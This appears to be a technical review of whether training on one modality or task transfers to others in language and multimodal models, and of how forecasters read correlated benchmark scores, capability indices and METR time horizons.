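An earlier scaling law suggests that interference between modalities can turn into a benefit as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and chemical structures written as text. They counted two datasets as separate modalities if a model trained on one was much worse at predicting the other, so code counted as separate from ordinary text.

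For pairs of modalities i and j in equal amounts, they fitted

L_ij = (L_i + L_j) / 2 − C_ij + A_ij / N^α_ij + B_ij / (D_i + D_j)^β_ij

The first part is the average loss of two models that each train on one modality. C_ij is the greatest possible benefit from training on both. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the modalities, which shrinks with more parameters and data. Once that added loss falls below C_ij, the joint model has a lower loss than the average of the separate models. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two are equal the competition barrier.

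For speech and text, the law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier as predicted. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing results, although it covers only one pair of modalities. Because the law describes the average loss for the pair, it can't show whether speech helped text, text helped speech, or one improved while the other got worse.

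Khandelwal and colleagues' formula has a separate loss for each modality and allows unequal mixtures, but it has no equivalent of C_ij. Both the interference and any benefit between modalities disappear with unlimited data and parameters. They argue that data from other modalities should not lower the loss on the target modality at that point, but they accept that a lasting benefit is possible when the aim is to predict paired data jointly. The two laws therefore imply different results for very large models, and which one applies depends partly on whether the task needs both modalities at once.

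Short-term trends can also be misleading. In one run, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and the speech loss stopped improving for roughly 15,000 steps. Such pauses were less common in larger models.

### Evidence from other joint models

Other experiments mostly support the finding that text helps image understanding. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares a joint model with text-only and vision-only models of the same size. The joint model was trained on the same text and images as the other two. Adding text substantially improved performance on images and audio, but adding images or audio did not measurably improve performance on language. Adding audio also helped on some image tasks, including reading text in pictures. This is consistent with a less prominent result from Khandelwal and colleagues, a coefficient of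 +0.346 from audio to image understanding.

Studies of the effect of images on text mostly find little change in average scores. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), for example, reports that adding up to 75 billion multimodal tokens to 250 billion text tokens left average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks about the same. This doesn't necessarily contradict the coefficient of −0.558. If all the added tokens were images, Khandelwal and colleagues' formula would make the text worth about 220 billion tokens instead of 250 billion, a difference that could easily be hidden in an average of benchmark scores.

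The average also hid that the multimodal models did better on questions about spatial relations, even though the questions contained no pictures. The advantage was slight in the smallest models and much larger in those approaching 3 billion parameters. As a control, *More Than Seeing* (2026) repeated the training with the visual content removed. The average over 15 text benchmarks hardly differed, but the models trained with the images scored higher on coding, general understanding and common sense.

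When text performance does fall, the captions may be a bigger cause than the images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with about as many multimodal tokens. Adding video without captions slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made them worse. Predictions worsened more when the captions' wording differed more from the web text. Since all of Khandelwal and colleagues' image data had captions, some of the interference they attribute to images may come from the captions' different style.

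### Disagreement about image generation

The clearest disagreement is over whether training on text harms image generation. Tong and colleagues found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation. They suggest that a model with better language skills follows written prompts more closely. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, reports that adding up to 200 billion text tokens to a fixed 50 billion visual tokens improved image generation even when the model received no prompt, which Tong and colleagues' explanation can't fully account for.

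The amount of image data doesn't explain the disagreement, because Khandelwal and colleagues also compared models trained on the same number of image tokens and different amounts of text. One difference is that Khandelwal and colleagues' models predict image tokens one at a time, while the others start from noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Another is that the Meta and Oxford models have separate feed-forward layers for text and images. These layers process each token individually, and separating them improved both text prediction and image generation in Tong and colleagues' tests. Tong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model also developed separate text and image experts, which Khandelwal and colleagues' models did not. Less competition between text and images for parameters could therefore explain the better results, but no study has changed only this feature and measured whether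 the effect of text on generation reverses.

The content of the data also matters. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding images of a single solid colour lowered text perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.211 compared with training on text alone, while adding natural photographs raised it by 0.075. Solid-colour images contain almost nothing that could help with language, so the improvement probably came from another effect on training. As with Caruana's extra outputs, a better score after adding a modality doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything useful from it.

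A mixture's proportions also don't show whether the data are paired, as a picture is with its caption. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small models on images of digits and recordings of spoken digits. One task was to give the last digit of the sum of a pictured digit and a spoken digit, so neither input alone was useful. Unpaired examples helped with the other tasks but never with this one. Even with paired examples, performance stayed at chance until the model had seen about 2,900 different pairs and had trained on them enough. Extrapolating from the early results would therefore have predicted no progress.

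### Single concepts in recognition and drawing

A model that improves overall at one image task may not improve on every concept in another. The Meta and Oxford researchers tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from the examples used to train the model to draw, but kept it in those used to train it to describe scenes and answer questions about them. They also did the reverse.

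Knowledge of colours and shapes did not transfer between understanding images and drawing them, in either direction, without further training. A model that had learned to recognise yellow objects was no better at drawing them than one that had never encountered yellow in either task. Knowledge of spatial relations, size and number transferred partly from understanding to drawing, but only number transferred the other way, and only slightly.

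Some transfer appeared only after further training. Models that had drawn a colour or shape learned to recognise it faster than models that had never encountered it. Recognising a colour first didn't help models learn to draw it faster. The models were small and the scenes artificial, but both tasks used the same network and the same kinds of data. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model can draw something because it can recognise it, and a little training may be enough to teach a model a task it has failed.

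## Reasoning learned from text and used on images and audio

Written reasoning problems are plentiful and easy to train on, while problems about video and sound take much more work to collect. Developers would therefore like a model to learn reasoning from text and apply it to other inputs. It is better to test whether this works by training on text alone and then measuring performance on images or audio. Joint pre-training is a poor test because the modalities compete for parameters while the model learns from all of them.

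### What text adds to image models

In an early experiment, described in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), researchers froze most of GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer trained only on text. They then trained only its input and output layers and a few small components. The adapted model performed about as well on numerical computation, image classification and protein folding as models trained entirely from scratch. The paper suggested that attention layers trained on language might suit computation in general.

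Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced this result to untuned learning rates. With well-chosen rates, pre-training on text still matched or beat training from scratch on all their tasks, but only when they fine-tuned the whole model.

Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, found a similar benefit for images. They copied the transformer layers of BERT, a language model, into an image classifier and added a new input layer for squares of the picture. This classifier did better on ImageNet than one that started from random weights, whether or not they trained the copied layers further. Trained weights may simply be easier to build on than random ones, so the result doesn't prove that knowledge of language helped.

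Their main experiments offer better evidence that content matters. They trained one shared network on labelled pictures and on sentences about the same categories, without matching any sentence to a picture, then discarded the text part. Starting from a DINOv2 image model, this raised average accuracy on nine datasets from 81.5 to 84.0 per cent. The largest gains were on cars (79.5 to 86.4) and aircraft (67.0 to 73.4), the two datasets on which ImageNet pre-training had hardly helped Kornblith and colleagues' networks. With a frozen image model and one labelled picture per category, the average rose from 45.5 to 51.4. Data from unrelated modalities gave no benefit. However, the sentences carried category labels, and the classifier started from the average text features of each category, so the text supplied direct information about the answers.

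Gupta and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model in which images and text both depend on some of the same underlying quantities. The information that each dataset provides about a shared quantity adds up:

I(images and text) = I(images) + I(text)

In the simplest case, with one unknown quantity, the variance of the best estimate is 1/I, where I is the total information in the data. If images provide 4 units of information and text provides 1, adding the text lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.20. In this model, extra data from another modality never makes the estimate worse. The model leaves out the limited capacity of real networks, and the interference during joint pre-training shows that this limit matters.

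### Text-only training for audio-visual reasoning

A newer approach starts with a model that already accepts text, images, audio and video, and trains it on text to improve its reasoning. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*. (They are a different team from the Cheng and colleagues who trained models on mathematics.) They froze the image and audio encoders and trained a small set of adjustments to the language model, first by SFT and then by RL.

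The most effective training text consisted of multiple-choice questions about written scripts that describe what a video shows and what people say in it. Answering them involves keeping track of people and events and combining evidence from different parts of the script. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on video and sound. Both copies had the same questions during reinforcement learning, but their supervised fine-tuning data differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of modality.

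| Benchmark | Base | Audio-visual training | Text-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 62.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Omni-Cloze | 21.9 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| OmniVideoBench | 29.3 | 36.7 | 37.0 |
| SocialOmni, "who" | 36.8 | 41.4 | 42.0 |
| SocialOmni, "when" | 57.4 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| SocialOmni, "how" | 56.7 | 69.8 | 79.9 |
| Video-Holmes | 24.4 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 24.3 | 30.2 | 30.7 |
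| WorldSense | 45.4 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| Average | 39.8 | 47.4 | 49.4 |

Text-only training did better than audio-visual training on eight of the nine measures and took 284 GPU-hours instead of 655. Its two-point lead falls to 1.0 point without the "how" part of SocialOmni, in which the model writes a short reply and another language model grades it. Almost all of the improvement over the base model came from RL, since the average after SFT alone was 39.9.

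The same training also raised the averages of three smaller models by 3.2 to 7.7 points. The evidence is weaker for the largest model tested, Qwen3-Omni-30B, which received only supervised fine-tuning. Its average rose from 50.5 to 53.1, but only because its "how" score rose by 27 points. Its other eight scores fell by about half a point on average.

The subject of the text made a large difference. When both stages used ordinary reasoning material, with general and mathematical questions in the RL stage, the average for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose to 44.6, about half the gain from scripts. Answering questions about a script is much the same task as answering questions about a video, except that the evidence is already in words. The full gain from scripts is therefore evidence that a skill can carry over to another modality when the task stays similar, but weaker evidence on whether skill at mathematics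 improves video understanding.

The scripts came from a video dataset, so the best text-only result still depended on descriptions of real videos. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues had a text-only language model invent scripts, questions and explanations. Training on these raised the average to 47.5, a gain about 80 per cent as large as the one from the original scripts. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without collecting any videos, provided the model being trained can already take video as input.

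They also tested the approach on OmniGAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns and combines evidence from different modalities. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on written records of agents at work, using 16,000 examples for SFT and 8,000 for RL. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the first attempt. The competing system, OmniAtlas, was trained on several modalities, and one stage of its training used preferences between answers.

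| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, base | 8.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| OmniAtlas, both stages | 22.1 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 13.3 |
| Text-only SFT | 16.4 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Text-only SFT, then RL | 14.8 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 13.1 |

Text-only training nearly matched OmniAtlas's overall score, but both systems failed about 87 per cent of the tasks. OmniAtlas did better on easy tasks, and the text-trained model did better on the others. The two systems differed in training methods as well as data, so the near tie doesn't establish that text is as useful as audio-visual data. More importantly, the base model could already take in images and audio. The experiment shows that text can teach such a model to use its inputs and tools better, but not that text taught it to see or hear.

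### Separating perception from reasoning

Perception here means extracting a fact from an image or recording, and reasoning means combining facts to reach an answer. Cheng and colleagues tested nine models on about 4,000 questions that each required one fact from a video, and average accuracy was 94.7 per cent. They then combined facts from the questions that all nine models had answered correctly to make new questions. Accuracy fell to 64.1 per cent on two-step questions and 62.3 per cent on three-step questions.

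The models had shown they could extract each fact they needed when asked for it directly. To answer a combined question, they also had to work out which facts mattered. Some of the drop may therefore come from searching for evidence, which involves both perception and reasoning.

The researchers also measured whether training could improve one ability without changing the other. For a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, they calculated the gradients of the reasoning loss, g_R, and the perception loss, g_P. They then removed the part of the reasoning gradient that points along the perception gradient:

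r = g_R − [(g_P · g_R) / ‖g_P‖²] g_P

A small step against r should lower the reasoning loss while leaving the perception loss nearly unchanged. On videos not used in the calculation, an ordinary step lowered the reasoning loss by 7.4 per cent and the perception loss by 2.1 per cent. A step of the same size against r lowered the reasoning loss by 6.0 per cent and the perception loss by 0.06 per cent. The two abilities overlap, since the ordinary step improved both, but they are partly separable, at least for small changes to this model.

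Complete text-only training, however, lowered all seven of the 7-billion-parameter model's perception scores, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points, while audio-visual training raised all seven. A short final stage of audio-visual RL, with about a tenth of the usual input data, brought average perception to 78.5, compared with 77.4 for the base model. The reasoning average fell by about a point, to 48.5.

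Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, looked for the same division in pre-training. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then connected each to an image encoder. In the smaller experiments comparing mixtures, every model received the same visual training (about 1 million captioned pictures and 3.5 million instruction examples), so differences between the final models came from the text.

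Most of these experiments used language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens of text. Visual reasoning kept improving as the share of code, mathematics and science in the text rose to 75 per cent. A little text describing how things look also helped, but adding more soon made little difference. No specialised kind of text consistently improved perception, for which the most effective single source was a broad collection of web pages. More reasoning text improved visual reasoning with each of three image encoders, but its effect on perception varied. Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from language pre-training and that perception depends more on the image encoder and visual training.

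Some of the evidence for this division is weak. Across 105 models, the correlation was 0.33 between scores on the two groups of reasoning benchmarks and 0.37 between scores on the two groups of perception benchmarks. Correlations between reasoning and perception groups were close to zero or slightly negative, but many of the scores were low, and random variation in low scores can hide a relationship. In another test, removing the perception examples from visual training hurt performance more than removing the reasoning examples, but there were three times as many perception examples (1.8 million against 0.6 million).

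The largest experiment fits poorly with the conclusion that reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning. Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, one with a mixture chosen for language tasks and one with more reasoning text. Both then received the same visual training, with more data than in the smaller experiments. The model trained on more reasoning text had a higher average visual score, 38.6 against 37.3, but it gained more on perception than on reasoning. Its scores were 2.7 and 2.1 points higher on the two groups of perception benchmarks, and only 0.7 and 0.3 points higher on the two groups of reasoning benchmarks.

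The models' written explanations also grew more in length than in soundness. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from 0 to 100 per cent, their explanations of visual answers became more than six times longer, while the share that a language model judged logically sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra length may be a style picked up from code.

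A model can also fail between perception and reasoning, when it extracts the right information but makes little use of it in its answer. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a model's ability to report what is in its inputs with its ability to answer questions that depend on them. As they added modalities, the reports stayed accurate while the answers got worse. Hiding parts of the video and audio representations from the model had little effect on the reports but substantially reduced the accuracy of the answers.

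The models paid much more attention to text than to video or audio while writing their answers, even when the text was irrelevant. An and colleagues therefore had each model first describe its non-text inputs in words, then answer using both the descriptions and the original inputs. This improved performance by an average of 7.29 per cent across seven models, without any training. The models' reasoning apparently works better on facts expressed as text. This may partly explain why text-only training leaves large gaps on video tasks, since it gives the model no practice at drawing evidence from video.

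### From speech and images back to text

Transfer can also run from other modalities to text. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) taught language models the same facts through several modalities and tested them only in writing. The models received each training question, such as where a fictional person was born, as text, as synthetic speech and as a picture of the printed words, and learned to give the same answer each time. The pictures and recordings added no information to the text.

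Recall on reworded questions about invented authors rose from 42.3 per cent after training on text alone to 57.5 per cent after training on text, speech and printed images, with more weight given to whichever form was hardest for the model. Paraphrasing the training questions raised text-only recall to 54.6 per cent, and combining paraphrases with all three forms raised it to 73.9 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from variety, which text can also provide, but speech and printed images improved recall beyond what paraphrases achieved alone.

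Kulshreshtha and colleagues explain this by dividing each training update into a part tied to the fact and a part tied to its presentation, such as the exact wording. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the training gain that carries over to a reworded question is

ν = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 + Π)

Here ρ is the share of the original wording's influence that survives rewording. Π rises when the model sees the fact in forms with little surface similarity. If ρ is 0.5, raising Π from 1 to 3 raises ν from 0.75 to 0.875. The easiest way for the model to raise its score on all the forms is to learn the fact they share.

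The approach was less reliable for removing facts from a model. It raised a measure of successful forgetting from 13.8 with text alone to 54.5, but results varied widely between runs. Adding it to paraphrasing lowered the same measure from 13.8 to 8.8.

Speech and printed text carry the same words as the original, so this experiment doesn't test whether learning from real images changes how a model reasons about text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied that question in 10 multimodal models. For each model, they took the average internal representation of text, subtracted the average for images and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, that separates the two modalities. They then gave the model text-only problems and removed some or all of that direction from its internal state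 h:

h ← h − α (h · v) v

Setting α = 1 removes everything along v, the direction that separates text from images. In Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on problems about following instructions to move through a space, but raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, so the damage was specific to v. Removing v also hurt performance on text problems about mental rotation and paper folding.

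Visual training seems to have had different effects in different models. When the researchers removed Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching design, accuracy on the directions task fell by only 2.0 points. This control is weaker if the two models learned their weights separately, because the same direction could represent different things in each. Text-only versions of Qwen already relied on a similar direction, and visual training strengthened the effect. The researchers also had to adjust the method between models, and in Chameleon-30B the effect appeared only after they calculated the direction differently.

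These tests show that the models use representations shaped by visual training when they solve some spatial problems in text. A model can come to rely on a representation without becoming more accurate, so the tests don't show that visual training made the models better at those problems. The gain on written spatial questions in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* is more direct evidence of improvement.

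## Correlated benchmark scores and what they let a forecaster infer

To find out whether training on one task improves another, researchers have to train models and compare them, but forecasters usually have only the published benchmark scores of finished models. These scores tend to rise together, so a model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat most of them at programming too. A forecaster can therefore use a model's mathematics score to help predict its programming score, but the correlation doesn't show that progress in mathematics caused the progress in programming.

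### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

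Scores on benchmarks in the same subject correlate only slightly more than scores on benchmarks in different subjects. The benchmarks are grouped by subject rather than modality, so this comparison doesn't test whether scores correlate more strongly within a modality.

The figures are also imprecise. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common, but two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's write-up also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one passage and 15 in another, and one passage reverses the two medians, although the summary clearly gives the higher median for pairs within a category.

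The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models they cover. METR's time-horizon benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so their ranking can more easily differ on other benchmarks. A high correlation may therefore reflect only the long period that both benchmarks cover.

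### One ability for each model

Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), into a single scale. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model m has one ability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability:

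expected score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 an ability of 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, the formula gives them expected scores of 27 and 73 per cent. With a slope of 0.3, the scores would be 5 and 95 per cent.

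A steep benchmark separates models well near its difficulty level but poorly elsewhere. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* attributes this to how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive to differences between models within a narrow range of ability. If they vary widely, it covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

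Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because results from other models tested on both show which benchmark was harder. A forecaster can estimate a new model's ability from a few benchmarks and use that estimate to predict its scores on the rest.

These predictions assume that one number describes each model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Individual benchmarks' rank correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each benchmark helps determine the index.

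Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a partial remedy. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's ability using only benchmarks from one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used this method and found that Anthropic's Claude models have usually done better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores predict. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

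### A general component and a weaker one

A single scale works well if most of the differences between models lie along one dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then repeats this for the remaining variation.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. A model that scores highly on this component therefore tends to do well across the benchmarks. Researchers often call such a dimension a general capability factor.

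The second component was much weaker, and only borderline statistically significant when compared with components from random data of the same size. The table shows the benchmarks with the largest weights. Good performance on a benchmark raises a model's score on the component if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
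| OSUniverse | Operating desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating desktop software | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores higher on this component if it does well on agent tasks, which require many actions towards a goal, and lower if it does well on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI. The component doesn't separate modalities cleanly, because OSWorld, an agent benchmark, also requires models to interpret images of the screen.

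Developers rarely test a model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. This common method assumes that models with similar known scores also have similar unknown ones. It may therefore exaggerate how well a single dimension describes the data.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that developers have to improve separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

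The history of AI has examples that resemble both isolated progress and transfer across tasks. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised models on many language tasks.

The training experiments on mathematics fit neither a purely deep world nor a purely contingent one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made Qwen better at planning but worse at using tools, which could not have happened in a purely deep world. Training on open-ended chat raised Qwen's mathematics score nearly as much as training on mathematics did, and that would not have happened if the world were purely contingent.

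Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every ability improved together. But they might still buy it if training on one industry's tasks also helped with others.

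The gap in Claude's mathematics scores may have narrowed because Anthropic put more work into mathematics, or because work on other subjects carried over. The published scores would look the same in either case, so a forecaster can't tell from them which happened.

Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by finding an unusual task that no developer has trained for and seeing whether scores on it follow the general component. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks where leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual tasks look less correlated than they are.

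The two explanations lead to different forecasts when spending changes. If the deep explanation is right, models keep improving even at tasks that no developer is working on, whereas under the contingent explanation they improve at a task only while somebody pays for that work. Epoch AI expects broad progress even under the contingent explanation, as long as investment keeps growing.

### A correlation without transfer

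Rising compute alone can produce a near-perfect correlation. Suppose a company builds five systems, each with ten times as much compute as the one before. Every system contains two separate networks, one for coding and one for law. The two networks share no weights or training data, and neither team uses the other's methods. These are their invented scores, with the last two columns showing the difference from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute:

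| System | Relative compute | Coding | Law | Coding, difference from trend | Law, difference from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 22 | 29 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 10 | 34 | 44 | −1 | +2 |
| C | 100 | 48 | 54 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 1,000 | 64 | 64 | −1 | −2 |
| E | 10,000 | 82 | 79 | +2 | +1 |

The systems rank in the same order on coding and law, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.99, and a single principal component would account for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Yet the legal scores would have been the same if the company had cancelled all its work on coding. Once the effect of compute is removed, the correlation between the last two columns is zero.

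The coding score still predicts the legal score well as long as the company gives both networks more compute. The prediction would fail if the company moved compute from the legal network to the coding network, because the coding score would rise while the legal score fell. A forecaster who mistook the correlation for transfer would expect both scores to rise.

Even if the last two columns had been correlated, that would not have proved transfer, because some systems might have had better engineers or cleaner data for both subjects.

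### Whether the general factor is mostly size

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to separate a general factor in benchmark scores from the improvement of models over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of the models had scores on the same five benchmarks, and one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in those scores. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77 per cent.

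Progress over time therefore explains 23 per cent of the agreement. The remaining 77 per cent is not a measure of transfer, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost. A large model may beat a small one on all five benchmarks for the same reason that system E beats system D.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the role of model size using results from a public leaderboard of open models. In a standard factor analysis, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn determine benchmark scores with some measurement error, and the dominant factor disappeared. The new ability estimates also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than estimates from a scaling-law approach. Information about particular abilities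 can therefore improve a forecast even when size explains most of the differences between models.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models with complete scores. With so few models, even unrelated scores on four benchmarks would typically produce a first component that explained about 60 per cent of the variance, so the decline could easily be due to chance. Krakauer acknowledges that there are too few models to confirm the decline.

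Krakauer also removed the general component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, removing it leaves each model with five numbers that add up to about zero, so if one is high, the others have to be low on average. This alone forces the average correlation to about −1/4, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

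The pattern of positive and negative correlations is more informative than their average. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated with scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. These pairs also had the strongest correlations after Krakauer removed the trend over time. The two mathematics benchmarks therefore fell into different groups, perhaps because one is much harder than the other. Benchmarks that share a subject may not measure the same ability.

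### Time horizons in different domains

A forecaster might hope to extend a trend from one kind of work to another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures progress with time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that the model completes half the time. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the probability of success is

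P(success) = σ(β · log₂(h / t))

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a typical β of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes has a 35 per cent chance on a task of 200 minutes and a 65 per cent chance on one of 50 minutes.

METR's main time-horizon trend comes mostly from software tasks. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks in several domains, and used other data for self-driving.

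| Domain | Time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not available |

A forecaster who assumed that computer use had the same horizon as software would have been wrong by a factor of at least 40. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. The growth rates were more alike, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind (21 to 27 months). At one every seven months, it would have been 37 to 47 months behind.

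METR had little evidence on whether lagging domains catch up, because its data included few domains with short time horizons. It also suspects that people build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster and more uniform than it is. Self-driving, the one domain not based on a benchmark, improved much more slowly.

Poor vision explains only part of the gap in computer use. The OSWorld paper attributes 75 per cent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where a model can read the underlying text of a web page. In January 2026, a METR researcher still estimated that horizons differed between domains by several orders of magnitude, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

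In some domains, the time-horizon formula doesn't work. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this small drop gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be misleading because a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. Software has exceptions too, such as SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

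The levels from 2025 are now out of date. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR's current software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even when the domain and task length match, a model's average performance is a poor guide to any single task. The same source reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

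### Benchmarks with similar labels

Forecasts should be easier when the benchmark and the target task seem to need the same skill. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested this for common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. The study ran 23 open models from six families on four popular commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks that draw on such knowledge, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and tracking a person's false beliefs.

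The benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP. False Beliefs had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the WinoGrande benchmark. TRIP involves judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. For recognising sarcasm, the result depended on how the researchers measured performance. Some correlations with tasks about implied meaning were negative. Choosing a model by its commonsense score would have worked badly, since models moved an average of six places between the benchmark ranking and the task ranking.

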